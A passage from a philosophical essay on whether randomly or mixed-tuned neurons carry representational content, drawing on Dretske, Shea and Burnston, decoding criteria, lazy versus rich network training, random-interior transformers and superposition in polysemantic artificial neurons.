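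The same thing happens without noise. In the XOR example, the first animal's readout gives its mixed unit a weight of 4. A red square makes the unit fire at 0.5, which pushes the output up by 2, towards "match". The right answer is "no match", and the readout reaches it only because the colour and shape inputs push harder in the other direction. In the peanut case, the state causes the movement that suits what it indicates, whereas this unit pushes towards the wrong answer for one of the two objects that make it fire.

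### How the reply depends on the learning rule

The case against Dretske is weaker if the brain learns one synapse at a time. An error-correcting rule changes each weight in proportion to the readout's remaining error and the cell's activity. If both weights start at zero in the example with A and B, the weight on B first rises, because B goes up with s. Once the weight on A has grown, the estimate contains too much n, and the rule lowers the weight on B until it reaches −2. So B's own tuning shapes its weight early in learning, and A shapes it later.

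A simpler rule might set each cell's weight in proportion to its own covariance with s and ignore the other cells. A would get a weight of 1 and B a weight of 0.5, so each cell's influence would come from its own tuning, as the objection requires. But the readout would be 1.25s + 1.5n, whose correlation with s is only 0.64, which is worse than using A alone.

Real circuits could lie anywhere between these two rules. In the fly's mushroom body, a synapse changes when dopamine arrives while its Kenyon cell is active, which seems closer to the simple rule. If so, each cell that was active during a shock might gain a modest content, such as "the odour that came with the shock". But if the dopamine signal shrinks as the fly's predictions improve, it reflects the predictions from all the other cells, and each cell's weight again depends on the others'. So whether a single cell represents anything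 depends partly on what dopamine neurons do, and we can't tell from the cells' tuning alone.

### Contents that fit too well

Someone may reply that the unit has a content, and that it just isn't a simple one. On this view, the opening neuron represents exactly the combination it responds to. Pohl and colleagues provide the tools to make the proposal precise. Besides sensitivity and specificity, they describe two other dimensions on which scientists assess representations. A response r to a feature s is *invariant* to another feature n if n makes no further difference to the response once s is fixed. Their measure is

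1 − I(n; r | s)/H(r | s),

where H(r | s) is the variability left in the response when s is known, and I(n; r | s) is the part of it that n accounts for. The other dimension is *functionality*, which means that the brain uses the information in the response.

If s is colour and n is shape, the opening neuron has no sensitivity to colour in the earlier noiseless case. Its invariance to shape is also 0, because shape accounts for all the variability that remains once colour is fixed.

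Now let s indicate whether the object belongs to the set {red circle, blue square}. The neuron's sensitivity and specificity both become 1. The invariance formula gives 0/0 because fixing s leaves no variability, but if the neuron has a little noise unrelated to colour or shape, its invariance to either is 1. By these measures, this awkward combination seems to be an ideal content for the neuron. Pohl and colleagues' remark that a mixed response is specific only to a combination of features might seem to support this.

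But any noiseless cell would score as well if s were defined as the list of objects for which it fires, and so would a patch of water that is either bright or dark. A perfect score is meaningful only when researchers chose the feature for independent reasons, such as wanting to know whether a region represents faces, rather than to match the response. Pohl and colleagues acknowledge that their framework isn't designed to settle what a representation is.

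Contents tailored to a neuron's responses also bring back the disjunction problem, since it's hard to see how they could be false. Pohl and colleagues don't expect representations to have perfect sensitivity, because a person who is bad at identifying trees may represent a tree as a beech when it isn't one.

A defender could say that the cell represents whatever *usually* makes it fire, so an accidental burst for a red square is an error. That allows some errors, but I'm not sure they are the right kind. A stair that usually creaks under adults may occasionally creak under a child, which is unusual but not a false report. A random unit seems more like the stair. Had its wiring made it fire for red squares and blue circles all along, the readout would have learned a weight of the opposite sign and worked just as well. The unit was not supposed to have any particular tuning, so an unusual response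 is not a failure to do its job.

New stimuli raise a similar difficulty. If the neuron in the opening example fires for a green triangle, its previous responses don't determine whether its content includes green triangles or the firing is a mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* gives a clearer example of a cause that isn't part of the content, in which a blow to the head might cause a state that is supposed to mean "dog". Many theories appeal to a state's function because of such causes.

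Functionality is the one dimension that a researcher can't secure by redefining s. Pohl and colleagues say that the best evidence for it comes from changing the neural response directly while keeping the stimulus the same. In a classic experiment, monkeys were more likely to report motion in a certain direction when researchers stimulated cells that preferred that direction in the middle temporal area, a part of the visual cortex. Stimulating cell B would lower the estimate of s by 2 for one extra unit of activity, even though B normally fires more when s is high. An experimenter who knew only B's tuning would expect the estimate to rise. So B is functional in that it affects behaviour, but it doesn't function as a representation of s.

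One reasonable test of whether a single cell represents something is to stimulate it and see whether the animal behaves as if the thing the cell responds to were there. The test is imperfect because stimulating one cell in a large layer might have no measurable effect. Stimulating many cells with the same tuning would make an effect easier to detect, but the result would tell us about the group rather than about any one cell.

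### Shea's theory and the size of the circuit

Nicholas Shea's 2018 theory is a more general attempt to say when a state has content and what that content is. It begins with *task functions*, which are outcomes, such as finding food, that a system produces reliably in varied circumstances and that evolution, learning or the system's own survival has reinforced. The system's inner states have *exploitable relations* to the world, such as correlations with the position of food. A state represents a condition when its correlation with that condition directly helps to explain how the system's inner processing achieves the task function. Shea later explained that natural processes tend to favour robust outcomes, and that relying on exploitable relations and internal computation is a good way to achieve them.

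One of Shea's examples is a toy vehicle that moves along a line to a power source. One component correlates with the vehicle's position and another with the source's position. A third is the difference between the first two, and it sets the vehicle's speed. These correlations explain how the vehicle reaches the source from any starting point. If a lamp shines from one end of the line, the first component might also correlate with brightness. But that correlation would explain the vehicle's success only with the additional fact that brightness varies with position, so Shea's theory selects position as the content, not brightness.

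An animal might earn juice when it responds to red circles and blue squares. If its brain has one cell for red circles and another for blue squares, and either can excite a third cell that causes the response, we can explain the animal's success step by step. We need to know what each cell correlates with to understand how the circuit works, so each cell, mixed or not, has a content.

Now suppose the animal uses 1,000 random units and a learned readout. It picks out the rewarded objects because the layer makes them linearly separable from the others, and reward adjusted the weights until the readout separated them. This explanation does not involve unit 417's preference.

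Still, Shea's theory doesn't strictly rule out a content for unit 417. It allows a set of components to carry the explanatory correlations together, and someone could describe the readout as an algorithm that adds up 1,000 weighted pieces of evidence, one for each unit. That explanation would be very long and would have to be rewritten for every animal. Burnston, in *Contents, Vehicles, and Complex Data Analysis in Neuroscience*, takes mixed selectivity to show that Shea is wrong to look for distinct contents in distinct parts of the brain. He proposes that patterns of activity across a whole population carry the content.

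Shea's theory also implies that a randomly tuned neuron can represent something. A newly formed random layer has no content, because nothing has yet stabilised any outcome that depends on it. But a random unit could gain content later, without changing its tuning, if a downstream circuit came to rely on that unit in particular. A better reason than randomness to deny that a cell represents something is that nothing uses it in a way that depends on what it responds to.

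### Mixed cells with a better claim

Some mixed cells do seem to meet these conditions. In the experiment by Wójcik and colleagues, training moved prefrontal selectivity towards the pairings of colour and shape that predicted a reward. If learning made a cell fire for blue squares and green diamonds because those pairings came before a reward, its tuning isn't an accident that a readout has to work around. A replacement from the untrained layer would do worse, while one from the trained layer would probably have the same tuning.

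The neuron's content may be "reward is coming" rather than "blue square or green diamond". On Shea's theory, content depends on which correlation explains success most directly, and those combinations of color and shape help the monkey only because they predict a reward.

The content "reward is coming" also makes it possible for the cell to be wrong. Suppose the experimenter secretly changes the rule so that a blue square no longer earns anything, and the cell keeps firing for blue squares until the monkey learns the new rule. Its firing would still be correct if it represented "blue square or green diamond", but it would be wrong if it represented "reward is coming", and that error would help to explain why the monkey keeps waiting for juice.

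We can't tell from the recordings whether the actual cells work like this, because the researchers didn't follow individual cells through training or stimulate them to see whether the monkey then behaved as if a reward were coming.

A cell might also represent something to do, rather than something in the world. Most discussions of Ramsey's challenge concern descriptive states, but Ward considers *directive* states, such as intentions, and argues that they are representations only if they can help to bring about an outcome through different behaviours. By that standard, a spinal nerve cell that makes one muscle contract is only a trigger. The cells at the back of the cortical amygdala that made mice approach a light are more promising, because approaching may require a left turn on one occasion and a right turn on another. If those cells set the goal while other circuits choose the movements,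 they could represent something like "go there", which would have nothing to do with the odour that excited them.

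## Whether the population or the readout carries the content

Even if no single expansion unit represents anything, the layer as a whole might. Burnston holds a similar view, that patterns of activity across many mixed cells have content. A random layer is a hard case for this view because a readout can learn almost any distinction from such a layer, and until a readout has learned, nothing depends on what the layer's activity is about.

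### Burnston's case against matching contents to parts

Burnston argues against "algorithmic homuncularism", his name for a common picture of how brains carry out algorithms. On this picture, each content in the algorithm has its own vehicle, in a distinct part of the brain, and the causal links between those parts follow the algorithm's steps. A circuit with one cell for red circles, one for blue squares and a third that either of them can excite fits the picture well. Burnston thinks populations of mixed cells don't fit it. His main example is a study of monkeys that had to switch between two tasks.

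Mante, Sussillo and colleagues (2013), in *Context-dependent computation by recurrent dynamics in prefrontal cortex*, showed two macaques a field of moving coloured dots. A cue told the monkey whether to report the main direction of motion or the more common colour by looking at one of two targets. They analysed 388 single neurons and 1,014 multi-unit signals (each the combined spikes of several neurons) from in and around the frontal eye field, a prefrontal area that helps control eye movements. Most cells responded to a mixture of motion, colour, context and the coming choice, and these mixtures formed a continuum without distinct groups.

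The researchers therefore described the population as a whole. They kept the 12 directions in activity space along which responses varied most, then used regression to find an axis within them for each of motion, colour, context and choice. While a monkey watched the dots, activity moved gradually along the choice axis towards one of the two answers, and the motion and colour signals pushed it sideways along their own axes. Strong motion on trials where only colour counted pushed the activity further than moderate motion did on trials where motion counted, yet it hardly affected the monkey's choice. So the brain had not filtered out the irrelevant motion before the signal reached these cells. The same was true of colour in one monkey, but in the other the colour signal was too similar to the choice signal to tell.

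To find out how the same signal could matter in one context and not in the other, Mante and colleagues trained an artificial recurrent network on an equivalent task and analysed how it solved it. In each context the network had a line of nearly stable states, and the position of its activity along the line stored the evidence so far. A brief input pushed the activity off the line, and the context determined where it returned.

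A simplified version needs only three coordinates. In the motion context, suppose the motion and colour coordinates each decay to zero at a rate equal to their current value, while

rate of change of choice = 0.5 × motion − 0.5 × colour.

In the motion context, a pulse of motion adds 1 to the motion coordinate and 0.5 to the choice coordinate, then adds another 0.5 to the choice coordinate as it decays. A pulse of colour adds 1 to the colour coordinate and 0.5 to the choice coordinate, but removes that 0.5 as it decays. In the colour context, the signs of the changes during decay swap, so only colour affects the final choice. The network can therefore change tasks without changing its single linear readout.

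### How many vehicles there are

Shea reads the same study as showing two vehicles. One carries the context, which is whether motion or colour will determine the reward. The other varies along two dimensions, one for the main direction of motion and one for the main colour. A further step combines the two vehicles to produce a choice. Shea argues that treating them as one would hide how the brain performs the task. He also denies that the second vehicle represents only the feature that currently matters, because that view would overlook how the other feature determines the choice when the context changes.

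Burnston replies that this division is arbitrary. Motion and colour could just as well have separate vehicles, or context could be a third dimension of a single vehicle. Every cell contributes to the measurement of every axis, so the analysis gives no reason to prefer one number of vehicles over another. He also denies that the steps are separate in time, because the population has a position on all four axes at every moment. If we choose a division only because it is easier to understand, he says, we have shown that the activity is consistent with an algorithm, not that the brain has a separate part for each of its contents. One could treat the whole population as one step in a longer algorithm that spans several brain areas, but other areas also contain mixed cells, so Burnston doubts that they would be easier to divide.

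Burnston's argument about time is the weaker one. A fuel gauge always has some reading, but a change in the reading can still cause something later. In the simplified equations, motion and colour affect the choice, but the choice does not affect them. The recordings fit this order, since the motion and colour signals had mostly faded by the time the dots disappeared, while the choice signal remained. Shea needs this kind of causal sequence, though here it runs between directions in activity space rather than between groups of cells. Burnston is probably right that nothing settles whether motion and colour are two vehicles or two dimensions of one, but the monkey's choice has the same explanation either way.

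In a review of Shea's 2018 book, the philosopher Frances Egan made the related criticism that his theory contains a pragmatic element he had not recognised. Shea responded in *Representation in Cognitive Science - Replies* (2019). His theory bases content on causal explanations, which he takes to be objective, so he can't simply let convenience decide what the vehicles are.

It is also uncertain whether the monkeys' brains work like the network. Soldado-Magraner, Mante and Sahani (2024), in *Inferring context-dependent computations through linear approximations of prefrontal cortex dynamics*, fitted two models to prefrontal recordings and found that they performed equally well. In one, context changed how the prefrontal cells acted on one another. In the other, context slightly changed the inputs to those cells. If the second model is right, some of the selection happens at an earlier stage,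 as we would expect on the picture that Burnston rejects.

Aoi, Mante and Pillow found that the code for these variables had several dimensions and changed during a trial (*Prefrontal cortex exhibits multidimensional dynamic encoding during decision-making*, 2020). Evidence first accumulated along a line, then the activity began to rotate. In a rotation, each of two directions drives the other, so the one-way order in the simplified equations would no longer hold.

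### Overlapping vehicles in a random layer

Burnston agrees with Shea that representations need real physical vehicles, but thinks these can share all their cells. He proposes that a neural system has distinct vehicles for several contents if variation in each corresponding variable has a distinct effect on the system's dynamics, and those effects lead the system to fulfil a task function. The prefrontal population would therefore have distinct vehicles for motion, colour, context and choice, because each affects the activity differently and the monkey chooses correctly as a result.

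A large layer of random rectified units that receive colour, shape and size comes close to meeting Burnston's condition even before any readout has learned from it. The layer is feedforward, so it has no dynamics of its own, but changes in colour, shape and size each alter its activity in a different way. The bucket of water would pass this part too, since each motor makes its own ripples. But neither the layer nor the bucket yet has a task to fulfil, so neither has any vehicles.

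Suppose a readout then learns XOR for colour and shape, and the animal earns food by using it. The effects of colour and shape now help to fulfil a task function, so the layer has vehicles for both. It has none for size, because the readout learns to cancel the effect of size. The layer gained these contents through changes in its output synapses, while its own activity stayed the same.

The random layer also fits Burnston's description less neatly than the prefrontal cells do. He says the task variables have independent effects, and Mante and colleagues found that a single set of motion, colour and choice axes worked in both contexts. In a random layer that receives only colour and shape, changing a circle to a square moves the activity in one direction if the object is red and in another if it is blue. The kernel values given earlier (1, 0.32 and 0) put these directions about 62 degrees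 apart. In a population of linear mixed cells they would be identical. So the random layer has no single shape axis, only an average one, and the difference between the two directions lets a linear readout compute XOR. Mante and colleagues found little sign of such strong interactions with context, so their population is not a good model of a random expansion.

Piccinini (2025), in *Neural Hardware for the Language of Thought*, defends the opposite view, that what a population represents is largely determined by what its neurons represent and how they combine. Citing Burnston, he allows that the content of some population patterns may be difficult to break down. On this view, in the earlier example of two cells that respond to a signal s and an unwanted fluctuation n, cell A could represent s + n and cell B could represent n + 0.5s, so that twice their difference represents s. But this works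 only because we have assigned each cell whatever content matches its response, and we could do that for any cell.

### More usable but no more informative

An expansion layer can't contain more information about the world than its inputs do. Let X be the state of the world, R the activity of the input cells and H the activity of the expansion layer. If X affects H only through R, then

I(X; H) ≤ I(X; R),

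where I is mutual information. This is the *data-processing inequality*. If the four objects are equally common, noiseless colour and shape cells carry 2 bits about which object is present. An expansion unit that fires only for red circles carries 0.81 bits. More units can raise the total to 2 bits but no further.

Input noise sets a limit in the same way. Suppose the colour cell gives the wrong colour on 10% of trials and is the layer's only source of information about colour. It carries 0.53 bits about colour, and a million expansion units can't carry more. No readout of them can identify the colour correctly on more than 90% of trials. Recurrent layers can reflect earlier signals that are missing from the current input, but their activity contains no more information than the whole history of their inputs.

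As in the XOR example, the expansion changes the format of the information so that a linear readout can tell every match (a red circle or a blue square) from every non-match.

Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, distinguish three conceptions of representation that separate these points. On the *information* conception, an internal state represents anything it carries information about. On the *usable* conception, the information must also be relevant to the system's goals, or in a format some plausible decoder could read, or both. On the *used* conception, the state must affect what happens downstream. They don't rank the three, because they think each suits different research.

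An expansion layer represents no more than the cells that feed it if representation is judged by information. It can represent much more if representation is judged by usability, although this depends on the decoder. Baker and colleagues compare this to an encrypted file, which could be said to represent its original contents only for someone with the key. Similarly, a retina might represent objects for the rest of the visual system, which can process its signals, but not for a simple decoder. If representation is judged by use, a random layer represents nothing until something depends on it.

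### When almost everything is decodable

The usability criterion causes trouble when a layer has many dimensions. P conditions can be split into two non-empty groups in 2^(P−1) − 1 ways, which is 7 for four conditions, 127 for eight and 8,388,607 for 24. If the layer has as many dimensions as there are conditions, a linear readout can learn every one of these splits. If linear decodability were enough for representation, a 24-dimensional layer responding to 24 conditions would therefore represent more than eight million splits, nearly all of them arbitrary groupings that no animal will need.

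Expansion makes this problem worse but doesn't create it. A linear readout of the colour and shape cells can already make six of the seven distinctions among four objects, and with pure cells for three variables it can make 51 of 127. Researchers rarely notice the excess because they usually test only the variables that interest them. Decoding the task rule from a high-dimensional region may not reveal anything specific to the rule, because an arbitrary regrouping of the same conditions might have been just as easy to decode.

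A decodable variable can also be a by-product. Burnston describes a 2015 study by Hunt and colleagues in which monkeys chose between options with different benefits and costs. Some cells in the orbitofrontal cortex seemed to encode the value of the chosen option. But the whole population's activity rose faster on high-value trials, and once the researchers accounted for the speed of this rise, chosen value explained nothing more about the cells' responses. They suggested that the signal was a consequence of how the population reached a decision, and not a quantity that some later step used.

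### Three ways to narrow the contents

We could count something as represented only if downstream circuits use it, only if a decoder trained on some conditions can read it out in new ones (cross-condition generalisation), or only if it lies along a direction that a readout has learned. These criteria select different vehicles of content, and they give different results for the random layer that receives colour and shape.

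| Filter | What counts as the vehicle | Contents before a readout learns | Contents after a readout learns XOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downstream use | Activity that changes what later circuits do | None | Match or no match |
| Cross-condition generalisation | A direction that separates two classes in the same way across other conditions | Colour and shape | Colour and shape |
| Learned readout direction | The part of the activity that the readout's weights pick out | None | Match or no match |

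A circuit uses only a few of the distinctions that a decoder could find, so requiring downstream use rules out nearly all of the excess content. The best evidence of downstream use comes from interventions. Baker and colleagues cite studies of the fusiform face area, where fMRI can distinguish faces from other things. Electrical stimulation of this area makes people see something like a face, and damage to it impairs face recognition but spares other visual abilities.

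In a 2016 study by Rich and Wallis, monkeys chose between two pictures that predicted different rewards. A linear decoder of orbitofrontal activity showed the population switching back and forth between the values of the two pictures, and never to the value of a picture that wasn't on offer. It switched more often when the values were close and when the monkey took longer to choose. This links the decoded values to the decision but doesn't prove that the decision depended on them.

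Even when a circuit clearly uses a state, the state's content may be unclear. Baker and colleagues give the example of certain cells in the frog's brain. Researchers have known for decades that these cells respond to small moving dark spots and control the frog's attempts to catch prey, but they still disagree about what the cells represent.

Cross-condition generalisation gives the most surprising result. Suppose a decoder is trained to tell red from blue using only circles, and weights each unit by the difference between its responses to the red and blue circles. Its output for any object is then the object's kernel value with the red circle minus its kernel value with the blue circle. This is 0.32 for the red square and −0.32 for the blue square, so the decoder classifies both correctly. A decoder trained the same way to tell a match from a non-match, using only the red circle and the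 red square, outputs 0.32 for the blue circle and −0.32 for the blue square. It wrongly classifies the blue circle as a match and the blue square as a non-match, because it has learned to tell circles from squares.

So by this filter, the untrained layer represents colour and shape, which it inherited from its inputs, but never a match, even when an animal relies on the layer to detect one. The filter is good at finding formats that would help an animal with new cases, but it is a strange test of what the layer currently represents, since it leaves out the only distinction the animal uses.

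Testing for a learned readout direction seems to give the same answers as testing for downstream use, but the results can differ. The cells at the back of the cortical amygdala that made mice approach a light affected behaviour without any training, so they pass the test of use but have no learned readout. A readout could also learn a direction without affecting behaviour if a later circuit doesn't use its output.

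This filter also identifies the vehicle more exactly. In the earlier XOR example, the weights on the colour, shape and red-circle cells were 1, 1 and −2. If all three cells fire 5 spikes per second faster, the weighted sum doesn't change. If only the red-circle cell does, the sum falls by 10. The vehicle is therefore one quantity that we can calculate from the activity, not the whole pattern, and the activity can change a great deal without changing that quantity.

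Recordings alone would not reveal this direction. The colour and shape cells fire at the same average rate for matches and non-matches, so comparing average rates would show a difference only in the red-circle cell, even though the readout needs all three cells. To identify the vehicle, an experimenter would have to know the weights or work them out by stimulating the cells.

The readout unit has a much better claim to content than the expansion units do. Training set its weights so that it would respond to non-matches, so it is supposed to detect something, and it makes a mistake if it responds to a red circle. A replacement that responded to different objects would make the animal fail. One could object that the readout unit is therefore the real vehicle, since the weighted sum isn't a physical state until the readout adds it up. This isn't decisive, because the weighted sum is a fact about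 the population's activity whether or not another cell computes it, much as a crowd has an average height before anyone works it out.

Errors show why the layer can't carry the content on its own. In the earlier replacement test, swapping one random unit for another without retraining the readout left the output with the right sign for only two of the four objects, although a linear readout could still learn the whole task from the new layer. Baker and colleagues describe a similar case, in which someone who has just put on prism glasses that shift the visual scene reaches to the wrong side of an object. The person's visual system still has information about the object's location, but the reach no longer matches it. To call the animal's response to the swap an error, we need to know which readout the layer feeds and what that readout learned to do.

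The layer can therefore have different contents for different readouts. If one readout has learned XOR and another has learned colour, the same activity can represent a match for the first and red for the second. A readout of one population is often also an input to another. A cell trained to signal a match might drive an eye movement directly and also project through random connections to a new layer. It would represent a match for the circuit that moves the eyes, while the new layer would mix its signal with others before any readout had learned to use it.

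## Hidden neurons in trained artificial networks

In the layers discussed so far, the input weights were fixed and learning changed only the readout. Training an artificial neural network usually also changes the weights into its *hidden neurons*, the units between the input and the output. A neuron that starts as a random expansion unit may therefore become something quite different, depending on how far training moves its weights.

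### Lazy and rich training

Suppose a network's output is α(aw − 1)x, where w is the weight into a hidden unit, a is the weight out of it and α is a fixed scaling factor. Both weights start at 1, so the output starts at 0, and the network is trained to output 1 when x = 1. Gradient descent, the standard training method, repeatedly adjusts each weight to reduce the error, and here it keeps a and w equal. If α = 100, aw must reach 1.01, so each weight grows by only 0.5%. If α = 0.1, aw must reach 11, so each weight more than triples.

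Researchers call the first kind of training *lazy* and the second *rich*. Hidden units respond almost the same way before and after lazy training, while rich training changes their responses to suit the task. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, treat the contrast as a simplifying limit, like the physicist's assumption that a gas has infinitely many particles.

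*A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a lazy network as effectively a kernel machine with a fixed representation. By the earlier argument about kernels, the hidden neurons of a large lazy network are about as interchangeable as random expansion units.

A lazy network has more ways to fit a task than a random layer with a trained readout, because tiny changes in its hidden weights also contribute to the output. For example, the rectified unit described earlier has a colour weight of 1 and a shape weight of 0.5. Raising its shape weight slightly makes it fire a little more for a red circle, a little less for a red square and no differently for blue objects. That pattern of changes (1, −1, 0 and 0) contains the product of colour and shape. Many small adjustments like this can add up to XOR without visibly changing any unit's preferences.

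Brandon, Chadwick and Pellegrino (2025), in *Emergent Riemannian geometry over learning discrete computations on continuous manifolds*, compared rich and lazy learning on a version of XOR. The network received the sine and cosine of two angles, and in the simplest case the correct answer depended only on the signs of the two sines. Networks that started with small weights learned richly. They learned to ignore the cosines, and their hidden activity had a low participation ratio. Networks that started with large weights stayed lazy and projected all four inputs at random into the 100 hidden units. Only the rich networks gave the right answers on a block of angles left out of training. The trade-off between discrimination and generalisation in random expansions therefore also appears in ordinary networks, as a result of the size of the starting weights.

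*Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks* (2025) made a second comparison, using a task in which the network had to decide whether two items were the same. A good general solution is a hidden unit with opposite weights for the two items, because its input is then zero for any matching pair, including pairs not seen in training. Lazy networks can't develop such weights. They relied on statistical differences between matching and non-matching pairs, and needed more training data the lazier their learning was.

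Real networks fall along a continuum between lazy and rich learning. *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy* (2025) reports that the size of the starting weights, the learning rate and the readout weights all affect a network's position, and that very different kinds of learning count as rich. *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* found that an intermediate regime sometimes generalises best. So there is no single answer to whether hidden neurons represent anything.

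### Transformers with random interiors

One way to find out how much the learned hidden weights matter is to leave them random and see what the network can still do. *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* (Zhong and Andreas, 2024) does this with transformers, the type of network behind modern language models. A transformer splits its input into tokens, such as words or digits. An *embedding* turns each token into a list of numbers, intermediate layers transform those numbers, and an *unembedding* turns the result into a prediction of the next token. Zhong and Andreas froze the intermediate layers at their random starting values and trained only the embedding and unembedding.

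The four tasks were addition modulo 199, finding the value that followed a given marker earlier in a sequence, adding ten-digit numbers, and checking whether parentheses balance. The table gives median accuracy on new examples for two-layer networks 1,024 units wide.

| Task | Only the unembedding trained | Embeddings and unembedding trained | Everything trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modular addition | 0.4% | 100% | 100% |
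| Finding a marked value | 17.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Ten-digit addition | 27.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Balancing parentheses | 92.3% | 100% | 92.3% |

The first column shows the classical random expansion. On modular addition, the trained readout learned 48% of the training examples but did no better than guessing on new ones, as one might expect with a high-dimensional layer.

Performance became perfect once the token embeddings were trained as well. Zhong and Andreas explain this as *subspace selection*, in which the embeddings steer activity into a few directions along which the random network already computes something useful. The trained embeddings for modular addition formed circles, as they do in fully trained networks, and attention patterns in the marker task resembled those of fully trained networks. No hidden weight had changed, so such structure does not show that training built a mechanism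 in the hidden layers.

This also limits what we can infer from a unit's random weights. In these transformers, each hidden neuron's weights are random, but its responses to particular tokens are not, because learning arranged the embeddings that feed it. If learning reversed the sign of the colour input to the rectified unit above, the unit would switch from preferring red circles to preferring blue ones without any change in its own weights. A unit's tuning can therefore have a history of learning that comes from its inputs, whereas in an expansion layer with fixed inputs, learning acts only downstream of the unit.

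The random interiors did much worse when a task needed many dimensions or a lot of stored information. When trained to memorise arbitrary associations between numbers, a full transformer learned 81% of them and one with a random interior learned 5%. On simple children's stories, the fully trained models had a loss of 1.35 and the best random one described had 2.64, which is roughly the difference between choosing among four equally likely next tokens and choosing among 14. The random model wrote mostly grammatical but largely nonsensical stories, and it needed a width of 512 to match a fully trained model of width 32.

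*Borrowed Geometry* (2026) made a stricter comparison, testing frozen layers from Gemma 4 31B, a language model, against frozen random layers of the same width. The pretrained layers did better on copying, scoring 0.18 against about 0.30 for the random layers, and on addition, scoring 0.21 against 0.38 (lower is better). On a third task, apparently a cellular automaton in which each cell's next state is the XOR of its two neighbours, the training loss with random layers stayed at chance for all 50,000 steps. Good performance on the 2024 tasks evidently doesn't show that random layers can replace trained ones in general.

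*Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) separated the contribution of the hidden layers from that of the embeddings on the task of identifying who did what to whom in a sentence. With trainable embeddings, frozen pretrained layers beat frozen random ones by 12 to 19 points on a 100-point scale. When almost all the embeddings were frozen too, the gap in the two larger models shrank to 3 or 4 points, though it remained statistically significant. The larger gap had reflected both the information in the hidden layers and how well the embeddings could adapt to them.

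### Superposition and mixed selectivity

A *polysemantic neuron* is an artificial neuron that responds to several apparently unrelated kinds of input. Chris Olah and colleagues published a well-known example in 2017, a neuron that responded to two types of animal faces and also to car bodies. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) recounts this example and treats polysemanticity as the counterpart of mixed selectivity in neuroscience. Both kinds of neuron are hard to label, but the leading explanation of polysemantic neurons is almost the reverse of random expansion.

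That explanation is *superposition*, the storage of more features than a layer has dimensions. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, write the hidden activity as

h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + f_d w_d,

where each f is the value of one feature, such as "the text is in French", and each w is a direction in a space with fewer than d dimensions. The directions must overlap, so reading out one feature also picks up some of the others. The scheme works because most features are absent most of the time.

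The smallest case has two features and one neuron, with h = f₁ − f₂. Suppose each feature is 0 or 1 and is present 10% of the time, independently of the other. The readout max(h, 0) recovers f₁, and max(−h, 0) recovers f₂, except when both features are present, which happens 1% of the time. Without the rectifier, the best linear estimate of either feature leaves half its variance unexplained, because f₁ and f₂ vary equally.

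| | Random expansion | Superposition |
|---|---|---|
| What goes in | A few variables | Many features, few present at once |
| Size of the layer | More units than input variables | Fewer dimensions than features |
| Mapping into the layer | Must be nonlinear | Can be linear |
| Reading out | A linear readout is enough | Often needs a nonlinearity to suppress interference |

The neuron h = f₁ − f₂ has linear mixed selectivity for the two features, so unlike an expansion unit it adds no dimension, but it is still hard to name. Shi and colleagues also compare readouts in larger layers. For a single linear map to recover every combination of active features, the layer's width must grow almost as fast as the square of the number of features active at once. More elaborate sparse methods can work with a width that grows roughly in proportion to that number.

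In *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025) trained small networks on logical formulas and found that each combination of inputs had its own code, a set of neurons that all computed it. As an illustration, suppose the inputs are 0 or 1, neurons 4 and 10 detect "x₃ and x₆", and neurons 4 and 7 detect "x₂ and x₄". Neuron 10 computes max(x₃ + x₆ − 1, 0). Neuron 4 serves both codes, so it computes max(x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₆ − 1, 0). If only x₂ and x₃ are on, neuron 4 fires although neither pair is complete. A readout for "x₃ and x₆" that requires a total above 1.5 from neurons 4 and 10 correctly stays off, because neuron 10 is silent.

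Neuron 4 closely resembles the neuron in the opening example, which fires for red circles or blue squares. It fires for either of two pairs, and its response to each is useful. But its firing alone doesn't show which pair is present, and detecting either one takes two neurons together. Adler and colleagues found such codes far more often than chance would produce them, and watched them form gradually from random starting weights. Most of the networks had a single hidden layer, so it is uncertain how common such codes are in large models.

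A neuron can be polysemantic without superposition. Shi and colleagues point out that rotating a set of features that don't overlap, as the earlier rotation did to the colour and shape cells, spreads each feature over several neurons. Polysemanticity can also arise by chance. Lecomte and colleagues showed in 2024 that some neurons become polysemantic even when the network has enough capacity to give each feature its own neuron. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) attributes this to starting weights that happen to place a neuron near several concepts. Hebbian learning similarly exaggerated the chance biases of prefrontal cells in the earlier model. These accidentally polysemantic neurons are the trained neurons most similar to expansion units, since their particular mixtures also arise by chance.

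Some polysemanticity may be an artefact of measurement. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* took the 30% of neurons in the language model GPT-2 that responded most strongly to each class of text, and found that the sets for two classes of film review overlapped by more than 60%. Sets chosen independently would overlap by 30%. But a neuron that responds to film reviews in general would appear in both sets, so the overlap need not mean that neurons mix unrelated meanings. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy* (2026) also notes that inputs counted as different concepts may share a word. A neuron that fires for river banks and for savings banks may be responding only to the word "bank".

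### What a learning history adds

Polysemantic neurons in a richly trained network have something that fixed expansion units lack. Let e be the target minus the output for some example, and consider a rectified unit that is active for it, with response h, input weights w_j and output weight a. Gradient descent changes the weights by

Δa ∝ e × h and Δw_j ∝ e × a × x_j.

A random expansion uses only the first rule. The second rule changes what a unit responds to, based on the effect the unit already has on the output. When the output is too low for an input, a unit that pushes the output up comes to respond more strongly to that input, and a unit that pushes it down comes to respond less.

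So a unit's tuning and its influence can come to fit each other. In the earlier XOR example, one animal's mixed unit pushed towards "match" even for red squares. Rich training could raise the unit's threshold and adjust its weights until it fired only for red circles, for which "match" is always correct. The unit would then be more like Dretske's peanut detector, in which learning gives a state its effect because of what the state indicates.

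Theories that ground content in learning therefore apply more readily to trained hidden neurons than to random ones, but they don't guarantee that each trained neuron has its own content. The error e depends on every other unit's contribution, so training may shape a neuron mainly to cancel its neighbours' side effects, just as it can give a readout weight the "wrong" sign. And in the lazy regime, the second rule hardly changes the unit's responses, so its tuning remains accidental even though training has adjusted every weight.

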